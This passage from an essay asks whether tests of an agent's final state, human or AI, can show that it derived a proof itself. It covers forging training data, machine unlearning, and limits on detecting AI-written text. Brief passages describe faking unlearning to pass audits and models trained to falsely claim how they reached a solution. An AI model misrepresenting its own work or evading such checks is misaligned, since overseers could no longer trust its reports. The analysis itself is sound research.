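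An examiner who wants to know whether Ben *understands* the proof has an easier job. Reid and Vempala measure a solver's understanding of an algorithm by how well it answers questions using its stored representation of the algorithm. To reach their top level, for example, a solver might have to compare the algorithm with an altered version and either determine that the two always give the same output or find an input for which they differ. Any solver that can do this passes, whatever its internal structure.

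They expect language models to build the representation from examples and explanations in their training data, and note that people also learn from explanations. When they checked the scale on students, they expected graduate students to score higher because of their additional training. People who studied should therefore score high on a scale validated this way.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) treats understanding as a mental model of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, rather than defining it purely by what someone can do. Such a model can explain why someone does well, but two people can have equally good exam results even though only one of them has it. Queloz and Beckmann would still test for it with questions, asking for the underlying principle, what would happen if something were different, or the answer to an especially hard case.

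They think we care about understanding because it tells us whom to trust with new problems and whom to learn from. The first reason concerns problems Ben has not met yet. The second assumes that people can pass understanding on to others, since a good explanation gives the listener some of what the speaker understands. If Ben's book was good, it gave him some of its author's understanding. A test of understanding that failed him because he had learned from a book would be a bad test.

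### What a fresh problem shows

To rule out copying, the examiner might write a new problem after the agent's last contact with the outside world and keep the agent isolated until it answers. If the agent solves the problem, it can't have taken the answer from someone who had already solved it. This is good evidence that the agent can derive solutions now. What it shows about an *earlier* solution depends on what the examiner doubted.

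Suppose an agent has produced a correct proof of an old theorem. The examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that it cannot derive such proofs and must have copied this one, a 25% chance that it can derive them but copied this one anyway, and a 25% chance that it derived this one. She sets a new problem, which we assume an agent would solve if and only if it had the ability to derive such proofs, and the agent solves it. That eliminates the first possibility and leaves the other two equally likely, so the probability that the agent derived the old proof rises from 25% to 50%.

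Any number of further fresh problems would leave the probability at 50%, because an agent that can derive proofs but copied this one will solve them all, just as an agent that derived it will. Fresh problems are therefore most useful when the examiner doubts that the agent can do the work. As agents get better, examiners will have less of this doubt, and fresh problems will become less useful.

Even the first rise may be too large, because the agent may have acquired its ability by studying the old proof. Ben can add up the even numbers because he read about the odd ones, so his success does not show that he could have found the old proof before he read it.

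The solution to a new problem may also already be in the literature. Feng and colleagues note that the answer to Erdős Problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had settled it. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce several of the AI solutions to Erdős problems, stresses that these solutions closely follow earlier human arguments. An agent that solves a new problem by adapting a method it read about has done some of the work itself, but it may have taken the hardest step from a source.

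### Notebooks, logs and the edge of the agent

If Ada kept a notebook while she worked, it may show the triangles crossed out on one page and the first square on the next. Reading it is not a final-state test, because the notebook is not part of Ada. She could be in exactly the same state today if someone had burned it. A server's log of an AI agent's steps is likewise outside the agent. Feng and colleagues, for instance, say they can use their internal logs to verify when Aletheia solved Erdős Problem 397.

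The second premise is about the present state of the agent, which is a small part of the present state of the world. Ada and Ben could be exactly alike while only one of them has a notebook in a drawer at home. This is why the argument treats the notebook differently, even though it too exists in the present and a historian who reads it is inferring the past from it. The premise doesn't deny that people can learn about the past from what exists now, as historians and geologists do.

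It is less clear what counts as part of an AI agent when the agent keeps files of notes and reads them before each task. The text in its context window is part of its present state, since its next word depends on that text. A copy of the same text on a server that the agent cannot reach is a record. A notes file that the agent can open during the test could be counted as either, so the examiner has to decide before she starts. If she counts the file as part of the agent, an agent that studied the proof can match one that derived it only if their files match as well. The file may then contain a very informative trace, but the agent may be able to rewrite it.

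## Third premise: different histories can end in the same state

Ada and Ben end up in the same state because the example stipulates it. Nobody expects two real brains to match in every detail, so for people the third premise remains a thought experiment. But a program's state is a finite list of numbers, and two such lists can be identical.

Different histories can end in the same state in three ways. An operator can copy an agent's state. A model that keeps no memory returns to the same weights after every session, whatever it did. Different training data can also change a model's weights in the same way. Copying and resetting are routine, but researchers disagree about how far different data can produce the same model.

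### Copying

A computer stores a network's weights as a file, and a copy of the file works exactly like the original. If a thief copies the weights that a company spent months training, no test of the two networks can show whether the company or the thief trained them.

Copying text gives a clearer example of an Ada and a Ben than copying weights does, because a copy of the weights may have some claim to the original's history. Suppose two identical machines run the same model. On the first, the model works out Ada's proof, which fills a page of its context window. The operator pastes that page into the context window on the second machine, in the place where the model's own writing goes. The two models now have the same weights and the same text, so each is as likely as the other to give any particular answer to a further question, even though only the first wrote the proof.

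In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments, a mismatch between question and answer revealed the inserted words. The second model also wouldn't find such a mismatch, because the same model wrote the page in answer to the same question.

An operator can do something similar with training. Suppose a model fails to find the proof nine times and succeeds on the tenth attempt. With the simplest kind of reward and one attempt per training step, the failures don't change the weights, and the success changes them just as training on the same words in a book would. If the operator then trains a fresh copy of the original model on those words, the copy takes the same step from the same starting point and ends up with the same weights, even though it read the proof and the first model found it.

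This shows that a text has no special effect on a model's weights just because the model wrote it. Studying and deriving may still usually have different effects, because books rarely contain, word for word, what a particular model would have written.

### Resetting

Suppose a deployed model's weights stay fixed and it keeps no memory between sessions. On Monday the model works out a proof for a user. On Tuesday it copies a proof of a different theorem from the web for another user. The operator clears the context window after each session. On Wednesday an examiner has both proofs and wants to know which one the model worked out.

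The model is in exactly the state it was in on Sunday. It would also be in that state if it had derived both proofs, copied both, or spent the two days translating recipes. If it can prove both theorems again for the examiner, it could have done so on Sunday too.

This case may seem too easy, because Ada and Ben both know the proof when the examiner questions them, whereas the model no longer has either proof in its context. The examiner would learn just as little from a person with total amnesia. But amnesia is rare in people, while clearing the context window is a normal way to run a language model. The examiner's question also still has an answer, because the model did work out one of the proofs and copy the other.

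The reset has to be complete. If the agent saved notes that it can open on Wednesday, or if the operator has since trained it on the two sessions, its state may differ from its state on Sunday. An examiner who arrived on Tuesday evening, before the operator cleared the context, could still find the web page in it.

### Different data, same update

Two agents that learn separately, without copying or resetting, could also reach the same weights. For example, a model might have a single weight, *w*, which it uses as its guess at a number. If a training example is the number *x*, the model's error is (*w* − *x*)²/2, and its gradient is *w* − *x*.

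Suppose one copy of the model trains on the batch {1, 3} and another on the batch {0, 4}. Their average gradients are

$$\frac{(w-1)+(w-3)}{2} = w-2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(w-0)+(w-4)}{2} = w-2$$

If both copies start from *w* = 0 and the step size is 0.1, both move to 0 − 0.1 × (0 − 2) = 0.2. If each copy keeps training on its own batch, both move to 0.38, then 0.542, and gradually approach 2. The batches have no number in common, but no test of the finished model could reveal whether it was trained on a 3.

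The match depends on averaging. If the batch contains only one number, you can work out that number from the update. For example, at *w* = 0, a gradient of −3 can only come from the number 3.

A match is also harder to get when the model has more weights. Suppose we add a second weight that guesses the *square* of the number in the same way. The squares of 1 and 3 average 5, but those of 0 and 4 average 8, so the second weight would move differently for the two batches. No two different pairs of numbers agree in both averages, but some sets of three do. The numbers in {0, 4, 5} and in {1, 2, 6} both add up to 9, and their squares both add up to 41. Larger batches make it easier to balance one example against another, but every extra weight is another value that has to match, and real networks can have billions of weights.

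### Forging and machine unlearning

The general result comes from research on *machine unlearning*, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. European privacy law gives people a right to be forgotten, so a woman might ask a company to remove her photographs from a model trained on them. The company could train a new model without the photographs, but that is expensive. It could instead adjust the old model's weights until they are close to those the new model would have had, and several researchers had defined unlearning as getting close enough.

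Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) objected in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with the photographs and training without them can give the same weights. If so, the company meets the definition without changing anything.

They call this *forging*: finding different training data that would have produced the same, or nearly the same, weights. Their definition uses a log of the training run, which lists the weights before each step and the batch for that step. To check a step, someone loads the listed weights, runs the training program on the listed batch, and compares the result with the next weights in the log. A second dataset forges the first if its batches can replace the original ones and every step still passes the check:

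$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, B'_t) \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are weights from the log, $B'_t$ is the replacement batch, and $g(w, B)$ is the result of one training step. The bars stand for the distance between two lists of weights, and ε is the largest error the checker accepts. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a forgery exact if the error is zero and approximate if it is small but positive. It also lets the two batches differ in size. In the one-weight model, {0, 4} is an exact forgery of {1, 3}, and so is {2}.

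The reason to expect forgeries in real networks is that averages settle down. Suppose that two people each draw a batch of *b* examples from the same vast supply. Let μ be the average gradient over the whole supply, and σ² the variance of a single example's gradient, added up over all the weights. If $\bar{g}$ is a batch's average gradient, then

$$P(\lVert \bar{g} - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

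If both batches are within ε of μ, they are within 2ε of each other. For example, if σ² is 1, ε is 0.1 and each batch has 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the probability that both batches are within 0.1 of μ is at least 0.98. Getting ten times closer with the same confidence requires batches a hundred times as large.

A training run has many steps, and a forgery has to match all of them. Thudi and colleagues prove that the probability of matching every step, within any tolerance above zero, approaches 1 as the batches grow, provided the number of steps and the number of possible runs stay fixed. They also prove that if someone can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples, almost any dataset can be enlarged into a finite dataset that can be forged using another with no examples in common. They do not show what such datasets look like. In tests on LeNet-5, a small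 network that reads handwritten digits, they got errors of about one millionth with batches of 1,000.

They conclude that two datasets with no overlap can produce "arbitrarily similar" weights, and that these weights will be identical in a computer because it stores only so many digits. The last step doesn't quite follow, because two very close numbers can still round differently. To two decimal places, 0.2049 rounds to 0.20 and 0.2051 rounds to 0.21.

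For Ada and Ben, it matters more that both batches come from the same supply. If one network trains on textbook proofs and another on its own attempts, their examples come from different supplies, which may have different averages. Larger batches would then make the difference clearer. In the one-weight model, a supply that averages 2 pulls the weight towards 2, and a supply that averages 3 pulls it towards 3, however large the batches. So the theorem shows that it may not be possible to tell from a model's weights which of many similar books it read, but not that reading and deriving lead to the same weights.

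Thudi and colleagues conclude that only the procedure can define unlearning. The most a company can claim is that it used a particular algorithm, and it has to let outsiders check that it did. Even a log is not enough on its own, because the company has the real log and may be able to forge another from it. (Looking only at a model's outputs is weaker still: Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, faked unlearning well enough to pass such checks about 97% of the time, without changing the model's internal representations.)

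Like origination, having been trained without a certain photograph is a historical property. But the conclusion may be too strong for unlearning, because the woman may mainly care about what people can now learn about her from the model. If training without her photographs would have given the same weights, people can learn nothing about her from the model that they could not have learned anyway, which might satisfy her. Matching weights would not satisfy a designer who told an agent to work out a proof itself, because her instruction was about how the agent arrived at the proof.

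### How exact the match has to be

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues reached almost the opposite result by requiring an exact match. They found conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable, meaning that no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights. The conditions held at every point they sampled from their training runs, including points the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They attributed the disagreement to details in the definition of forging. These details matter in practice because small errors grew during training until the final models were noticeably different. Baluta's announcement of a talk on the work presented the test as a way to settle lawsuits in which artists accuse companies of training on their work.

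In the one-weight model, small errors shrink. If the batch {1, 3.1} replaces {1, 3} in the first step, *w* becomes 0.205 instead of 0.2, and each later step on the original batch reduces the gap by a tenth. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove something similar for bowl-shaped losses, provided that the steps are small enough and any later replacements also match closely. But a neural network's loss usually has many valleys, and a small change can lead training into a different one.

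The checker restarts from the logged weights before each step, so errors don't build up as they would in a real training run. A forged log can therefore pass the check at every step even if training on the forged data would have produced different final weights. The third premise is about where two histories end, so approximate forging supports it less than it first appears to.

Requiring an exact match can be unfair, though, because repeating the steps in a genuine log may not give exactly the same result. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. But adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most networks train, the order often depends on quick speed tests, so repeating a step on the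 same data can give slightly different weights.

If a forger's errors are no larger than this noise, he can blame them on the hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the noise by training four models and then repeating their steps from the log. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the repeated weights were never more than about 10⁻⁶ from the originals, and for LeNet with batches of 100 the distance was about 10⁻⁸. Training often uses shorter number formats to save time, and these gave more noise:

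| Model and training data | Number of weights | Largest noise, float16 format | Largest noise, bfloat16 format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| VGGmini, small photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

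They then tried the existing forging methods on the same models. When they had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest noise at 32-bit precision and in float16, and about 100 times the largest noise in the coarser bfloat16 format. An error of one millionth is about a hundred times the noise that Suliman and colleagues found for LeNet.

Replacing a single example was easier, because the rest of the batch stayed the same. Even then, the errors at the two finer precisions were from about ten to nearly 100,000 times as large as the noise. They fell to roughly the level of the noise only in bfloat16 with one example in a hundred replaced, and some of those errors were still ten times as large as the noise.

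The errors were smallest when the model already did well on the example being replaced. Such an example has a small gradient and hardly moves the weights, so almost any other easy example can take its place. If this carries over to language models, a forger could easily replace one more page of familiar arithmetic, but would find it hard to replace the page from which a model learned a proof.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri found a similar pattern in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023). They used forged logs to dispute membership inference, which means judging from a trained model whether a given item was in its training data. They could produce an acceptable log for at least 98.8% of the examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs, though they accepted errors of the kind that Suliman and colleagues later found too large. They could not produce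 one for outliers, the examples least like the rest.

These results show that it is hard to fake a training log, but they don't provide a test that could tell one history from another using only the finished model. Suliman and colleagues detect a forgery by loading weights saved partway through training, repeating one step on the batch named in the log, and measuring the difference. An examiner who has only the finished model has no earlier weights to load and no batch to repeat. The conditions that Baluta and colleagues found also apply to weights saved during training.

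### How rare a match is

Perhaps a better forger could get an exact match. Suliman and colleagues looked into this for fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. For batches of one labelled example they prove it impossible, as it is in the one-weight model. For larger batches, they prove that there are infinitely many exact forgeries whenever

$$d\,b > d_1(d + b)$$

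where *d* is the number of input values in each example, *b* is the batch size and $d_1$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. Roughly, the left side counts the input values that the forger can adjust, and the right side counts the equations that the adjustments have to satisfy. For a batch of 32 digit images with 784 pixels each, and a network with 8 hidden units, that is 25,088 values against 6,528 equations. They built a forgery of this size, with an error of about 10⁻⁷.

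But the forged images may not be valid images. The equations may require a pixel darker than black, which no image file allows. If the one-weight model could train only on 1s and 3s, no other pair would match {1, 3}. Suliman and colleagues knew of no efficient way to find forgeries made of permitted values, and suspected that doing so may not be feasible. Forging text might be even harder, because a forger can make a pixel slightly darker but can only change a word by replacing it with another.

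Dixit and colleagues approach the question by measuring how much room there is for a forgery. For a given training example, they consider every possible data point whose gradient is within ε of that example's gradient, and ask how much of the space of possible data these points fill. In the one-weight model they fill an interval of length 2ε. For a broad class of models, Dixit and colleagues prove that the volume shrinks at least as fast as

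$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where *d* is the number of values in a data point and *r* is, roughly, the number of directions in which one can change the point with little effect on the gradient. In linear regression, *r* is 2. With ten values per data point, the exponent is then 4, so a tolerance ten times as strict reduces the bound 10,000-fold. They prove a similar bound for batches. Someone drawing data at random would almost never come across a forgery, and a forger who constructed one would probably have to use data odd enough for an auditor to notice.

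This is consistent with the theorem that forging becomes almost certain with large batches, because Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the batches grow, while Dixit and colleagues fix the batch size and make the tolerance stricter. In the one-weight model, two random batches of a million numbers will very probably have averages within 0.01 of each other, but those averages will very rarely agree to twelve decimal places. The third premise is that the agents end in the *same* state, so the stricter tolerance is the relevant one for two models trained separately on batches of ordinary size.

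Even training on the same data may not produce identical weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, addresses the problem that different types of GPU will not repeat a training run exactly unless someone controls the rounding. If one network learned a proof from a book and another was rewarded for finding it, we should not expect their weights to agree in every digit. Identical end states are very hard to produce by independent training, though copying or resetting a network produces them easily.

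But an examiner can't determine which of two networks derived the proof just by finding that their weights differ. Two networks that read the same book on different chips would have different weights too. She would need a difference that tends to go with deriving the proof rather than studying it.

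## What the argument proves and what it does not

Whether an examiner could find such a difference depends on what the argument rules out. It clearly rules out certainty about Ada and Ben, because they are exactly alike. Its implications for ordinary learners, who usually differ, are less clear, so we need to state the argument more carefully.

### The proof

Suppose the examiner either passes an agent, judging that it derived the proof, or fails it.

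1. Ada derived the proof, Ben studied it, and both are now in the same state, *s*.
2. An agent's chance of passing a final-state test depends on its history only through its state.
3. Therefore Ada and Ben have the same chance of passing.
4. A test that was always right would pass Ada and fail Ben.
5. Therefore no final-state test is always right.

The third line follows because, once we know the state, adding the history makes no difference:

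$$P(\text{pass} \mid s, \text{derived}) = P(\text{pass} \mid s) = P(\text{pass} \mid s, \text{studied})$$

If this probability is *p*, the examiner wrongly fails Ada with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly passes Ben with probability *p*. These add up to 1, so the examiner can lower one only by raising the other.

A more cautious examiner might pass only the agents she is certain about and give no verdict on the rest. One shared end state does not rule this out. If some derivers end in a state that nobody else can reach, she could pass only them and never be wrong. Ruling this out requires the stronger premise that any state a deriver can end in is also open to some agent that did not derive the proof. This is true of language models, since an operator can paste one model's working into another's context window. It is true of people only in the sense that a Swamp-Ada is possible. Given this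 premise, a test that never credits the wrong agent cannot credit anyone.

People might draw any of these conclusions from the argument:

- No final-state test is infallible across all possible agents.
- No final-state test gives any evidence of origin.
- No final-state test can be relied on when learners can aim for the deriver's state.

The argument proves that no test is infallible, but not that tests give no evidence. That depends on how often people who study a proof end up in the same state as people who derive it, which the argument doesn't establish. When learners aim for that state, a test's reliability depends on how much effort they need to reach it.

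### Evidence without certainty

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, give a small example in which a system's present state is evidence of its past state but does not prove it. The system is always in state 0 or state 1. If it was in state 0 earlier, the probability that it is in state 0 now is 0.96. If it was in state 1 earlier, the probability that it is in state 1 now is 0.98. Either past state can lead to either present state, so finding the system in state 0 does not prove that it started there. But the finding is 0.96/0.02 = 48 times as probable if the system started in state 0 as if it started in state 1.

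The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the name "Law of Likelihood" to the principle that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The statistician Richard Royall proposed measuring the strength of the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is 48 here, and counting a ratio of 8 or more as strong.

Strong evidence for a hypothesis need not make it probable. If only one system in a hundred started in state 0, finding a system in state 0 now raises the odds that it started there from 1:99 to 48:99, and the probability from 1% to about 33%.

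A final-state test would give no evidence of origin only if derivers and studiers were equally likely to get each result. That could happen because the test doesn't measure any difference between them, or because they are equally likely to end in each state. The third premise is only that they *can* end in the same state, which is a much weaker claim.

### How far apart the pass rates can be

We can work out how much a test could reveal from how often each history leads to each state. Let $P_{\text{der}}(s)$ be the probability that a deriver ends in state *s*, $P_{\text{stu}}(s)$ the same for a studier, and *f*(*s*) the probability that the examiner passes an agent in that state. Since history affects the result only through the state, the difference between the two groups' pass rates is

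$$\sum_s \bigl(P_{\text{der}}(s) - P_{\text{stu}}(s)\bigr)\, f(s)$$

Each *f*(*s*) lies between 0 and 1. To make the sum as large as possible, the examiner should pass everyone whose state is more likely after deriving and fail everyone else. The gap then equals the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, define as the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. When we can list the states, this comes to

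$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s \lvert P_{\text{der}}(s) - P_{\text{stu}}(s) \rvert$$

The sum is halved because it counts the difference twice. Each distribution adds up to 1, so whatever one has extra in some states it must lack in others. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. No final-state test can have a gap in pass rates larger than TV.

If the examiner is as likely to meet a deriver as a studier, her accuracy is half the derivers' pass rate plus half the studiers' failure rate. That is (1 + gap)/2, so the best she can do is

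$$\frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the same limit to judging whether a person or an AI wrote a finished essay, and gives the minimum error as (1 − TV)/2. The error can be zero only if no essay could have come from both sources. Schnell calls it "audacious" to assign ordinary prose no chance of having a human author. Claiming that no reader of Ada's proof could end up in the same state as her would be nearly as audacious.

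Schnell also considers an examiner who chooses each question based on earlier answers. She can ignore the answers and use a fixed list, so the best adaptive examination is at least as good as the best questionnaire, and it may be much better. But if all the answers come from one agent, they depend on its state at the start. Good questioning brings the examiner closer to the limit set by the states, but cannot take her past it.

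This is why asking Ben more questions eventually stops helping. More data can overcome a small difference when the samples are independent. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether a bot or a person runs a Twitter account. One post may provide little evidence, but with many independent posts the total variation distance between the two possibilities approaches 1 exponentially fast. Ben's answers all depend on what studying did to him, so they are not independent samples of what studying does to people.

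The bound also applies to membership inference. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, assume that the tester knows the weights, the training method and the distribution that the data came from. She sees the model and an item that is equally likely to be from the training set or new, and must decide which it is. Her best accuracy is again (1 + TV)/2, where TV is now the distance between the distribution of a model paired with one of its own training items and that of a model paired with a new item. They prove that this accuracy approaches 100% for certain models that fit their training data almost perfectly. If the weights depend only on averages over *n* training items, as in the one-weight model, then under mild conditions the distance is at most a constant divided by √*n*, so membership is hard to detect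 when the training set is large.

Aubinais and colleagues had to define accuracy for a training procedure rather than a single trained model, because once the training set is fixed, a rule that just lists its members is always right without looking at the weights. Likewise, an examiner who passes everybody is always right about Ada, so an error rate has to describe a population of learners.

A test's error rate may not carry over to another population either. Schnell reports that in 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors attributed 61.3% of the essays to AI. Another team, which built detectors for one standard graduate admissions test, reported almost perfect results and no bias against non-native writers. An examiner who knows how often her test wrongly credits schoolchildren therefore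 does not know how often it will wrongly credit mathematicians or language models.

### An example with three states

Suppose that everyone who learns Ada's theorem ends in one of three states. Some people master the proof and also remember the dead ends they tried along the way. Others master it but remember no dead ends, and the rest can only recite it. The probabilities below are invented:

| State | Derivers | Studiers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of derivation, from even odds |
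|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery with remembered dead ends | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| Plain mastery | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Rote recall | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

The probabilities differ by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 1.0. TV is half of that, or 0.5, so the best possible accuracy at even odds is 75%. The examiner achieves it by passing only people who remember dead ends. Out of 100 derivers and 100 studiers, she passes 60 derivers and 10 studiers, so she is right about 60 derivers and 90 studiers, or 150 people out of 200.

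Of the 70 people she passes, 60 (86%) derived the proof. A likelihood ratio of 6 is useful evidence, though it falls short of Royall's benchmark of 8. It is more than enough to refute the claim that final-state tests give no evidence of origin because both histories can lead to the same state.

Most examinations don't ask about dead ends. A test that only separates mastery from rote recall passes all 100 derivers and 60 of the 100 studiers, so its gap is 0.4 and its accuracy is 70%. It is a good test of understanding but a weak test of origination, because passing it raises the probability that an agent derived the solution from 50% to only 62.5% (100 of the 160 who pass).

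Failing it is more informative. In this example, anyone who can only recite the proof must have studied it, so the examiner can be certain that they did not derive it. She has no such certainty about anyone she passes. (Even the certainty about reciters depends on the zero in the table. If one deriver in a thousand forgot everything but the words, it would be gone.)

Suppose the examiner has promised to credit at most 5% of studiers. Passing everyone who remembers dead ends breaks the promise, because it credits 10% of them. If she instead tosses a coin for each person who remembers dead ends and passes only those who get heads, she credits 5% of studiers and 30% of derivers. No test with the same limit on false credit can credit more derivers here. So a final-state test can certify origination in the weaker sense, within a known error rate, but it turns away most of the people who deserve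 the credit.

The 86% figure also assumes that people who know the proof are equally likely to have derived it or studied it. If one in ten derived it, then among 1,000 of them, 60 derivers and 90 studiers remember dead ends, so someone who passes the test has a 40% chance of having derived the proof. In a more extreme example from Schnell, a detector correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, only 16% of the essays the detector flags are AI-written. Far more people read proofs than discover them, so an examiner who knows nothing else about Ada should start with a low probability that she derived the proof.

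The test weakens further as time passes. According to a theorem that Sober and Steel call the Data Processing Inequality, if the past affects a result or a later state only through the present state, neither can contain more information about the past than the present state does. Suppose that within a year half of the people who remember their dead ends forget them. The probabilities become 0.3, 0.7 and 0 for derivers and 0.05, 0.55 and 0.4 for studiers, and TV drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Remembering a dead end has the same likelihood ratio as before, but fewer derivers now remember one.

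The example also suggests looking for features that serve no purpose. Sober and Steel recall Darwin's warning that useful features are poor evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are good for swimming, not because they inherited them from a recent common ancestor. A useless feature that two species share is much harder to explain without common ancestry. Similarly, being able to explain the proof is poor evidence of having derived it, because Ada and Ben both have reason to acquire that ability and a good book supplies it. A memory of ten wasted minutes with triangles is useless, so it is more likely to have come from the derivation itself.

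That reasoning breaks down as soon as somebody gives credit for remembering triangles.

### Learners who aim for the deriver's state

The table describes studiers who only wanted to learn the proof. If a prize depends on remembering dead ends, Ben has a reason to acquire some. He could read Ada's notebook along with the proof, or spend an evening trying ideas that he knows will fail. Suppose that a fraction *q* of studiers prepare so well that they end in the three states as often as derivers do, while the rest carry on as before. The distance between the groups is then

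$$\text{TV}_{\text{new}} = (1 - q) \times 0.5$$

If half of them prepare, it falls to 0.25 and the best accuracy falls to 62.5%. Remembered dead ends then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.35, or about 1.7. If all of them prepare, both groups have probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so every test has the same pass rate for both and the best accuracy is 50%.

The groups can match in this way even if no studier resembles any deriver, because the match depends only on how often each state occurs in each group.

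*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) makes the same point about text. It limits the AUC of any detector, the measure of success that Rmus and colleagues used, to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.5 the limit is 0.875, at 0.25 it is about 0.72, and at 0 it is 0.5, the same as guessing. In the paper's experiments, the estimated distance between human and AI text shrank as language models improved. This didn't require anyone to try to fool a detector, because the models were already learning to write like people. Similarly, a training program that rewarded convincing accounts of how a proof came about could teach a model to say it remembers triangles, whether or not it does.

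Whether learners will match the derivers depends on how much effort it takes. Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Test Design under Falsification* (2022) models an agent who wants approval and can disguise the state that a test examines, with larger disguises taking more effort. Its examples include carmakers whose software lowered emissions only during tests, and teachers who teach to the test. If disguise takes no effort, any test has to approve everyone equally often, so it reveals nothing. If disguise is hard enough, the best test sorts people perfectly, because no unqualified person finds it worth the effort.

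Between these extremes, the best test gives unqualified people some chance of passing so that they won't bother with the disguise. Suppose Ben values a pass at 1 and the effort of getting into a deriver's state at −0.7. If the examiner passes everyone in a deriver's state and nobody else, Ben gains 0.3 by making the effort. If she also passes 30% of the people who are plainly studiers, he does just as well by staying as he is. She then credits 30% of studiers instead of all of them, and if half the candidates are derivers, her accuracy is 85% instead of 50%.

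In this simple case, the gap in pass rates cannot exceed the cost of imitation divided by the value of a pass. If the gap were larger, every studier would imitate and it would disappear. The examiner is therefore limited both by how much the groups differ when nobody is trying to pass and by how much it would cost to remove that difference.

A larger prize tightens the second limit. If the prize doubles and the cost of imitation stays the same, the largest gap falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, find a related problem for an employer who keeps testing a new worker and cannot commit herself to future decisions. A more informative test gives a bad worker more reason to imitate a good one, so she has to keep the test weak enough that imitation isn't worthwhile. When the cost of imitation is low and probation is expensive, her best choice is to hire or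 fire at once, without testing.

Copying the end state can take almost no effort with language models, since an operator who has one model's derivation can paste it into another. No final-state test is reliable against an operator who is willing to do that. Ben would find it harder. He can learn a story about triangles in an evening, but he doesn't know in advance whether the examiner will ask which triangles he tried, why they looked promising or what made him give up. The models that Rmus and colleagues trained to imitate people were much less convincing on features that the training had left out. An examiner who keeps her methods secret can therefore make copying harder, at least until studiers find out what she looks for.

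### If Ben has to do all the reasoning again

Suppose the examiner finds a feature that Ben can acquire only by going through all of Ada's reasoning himself. If Ben does that, has he originated the proof?

In *L’Invention Mathématique*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré says that when he repeats a proof he has learned, he feels he could have invented it. He admits that this is often an illusion, but adds that even then "I myself re-invent it in so far as I repeat it". A proof is a series of steps in a particular order, and someone who understands why they come in that order doesn't have to memorise them. Ben does more when he rebuilds the proof from the growing square than when he recites it.

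Kant was less generous to people who learn a philosophical system from someone else. He calls such a person "merely a plaster-cast of a living man" in a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Immanuel Kant on Reason’s Role in Understanding*. He says that if we dispute one of the system's definitions, the learner does not know where to get another. Kant made an exception for mathematics, which he thought people could learn from others and still know through reason. His description of the learner does not fit Ben, who can adapt the proof to cubes.

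But Kant's complaint is about what the learner can do now, which is a matter of understanding. Poincaré's "re-invent" comes closer to origination, though whether re-inventing counts as origination depends on how Ben went through the reasoning.

If he followed Ada's notebook and checked each step, he did the reasoning but took its direction from her. If the notebook had contained the proof with two rows of odd numbers, he would have worked through that one instead. He did not come up with the proof himself, so if following along is enough to give him the feature, the examiner will wrongly pass him.

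Perhaps following along is not enough, and only a search without the solution produces the feature. Ben can hardly search for a proof he already knows, but the operator of a language model could go back to weights saved before the model read the book and let it look for the proof. If the model finds one, it has originated the proof, and the examiner is right to pass it, even though the operator meant to fake a derivation. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) similarly distinguishes an agent who manipulates a test from one who invests in changing the attributes the test is meant to measure.

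A feature of this kind would be the best a designer could hope for, because faking it would take as much work as deriving the solution. But it would not show when the model derived the solution. If the operator published a copied proof in March, claiming that the model had derived it, and the model did derive it in April, an examiner in May would find the feature even though the March claim was false. Nothing in a model's context window can be such a feature, because the window holds only text and an operator can paste text in.

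### Does the argument prove too much?

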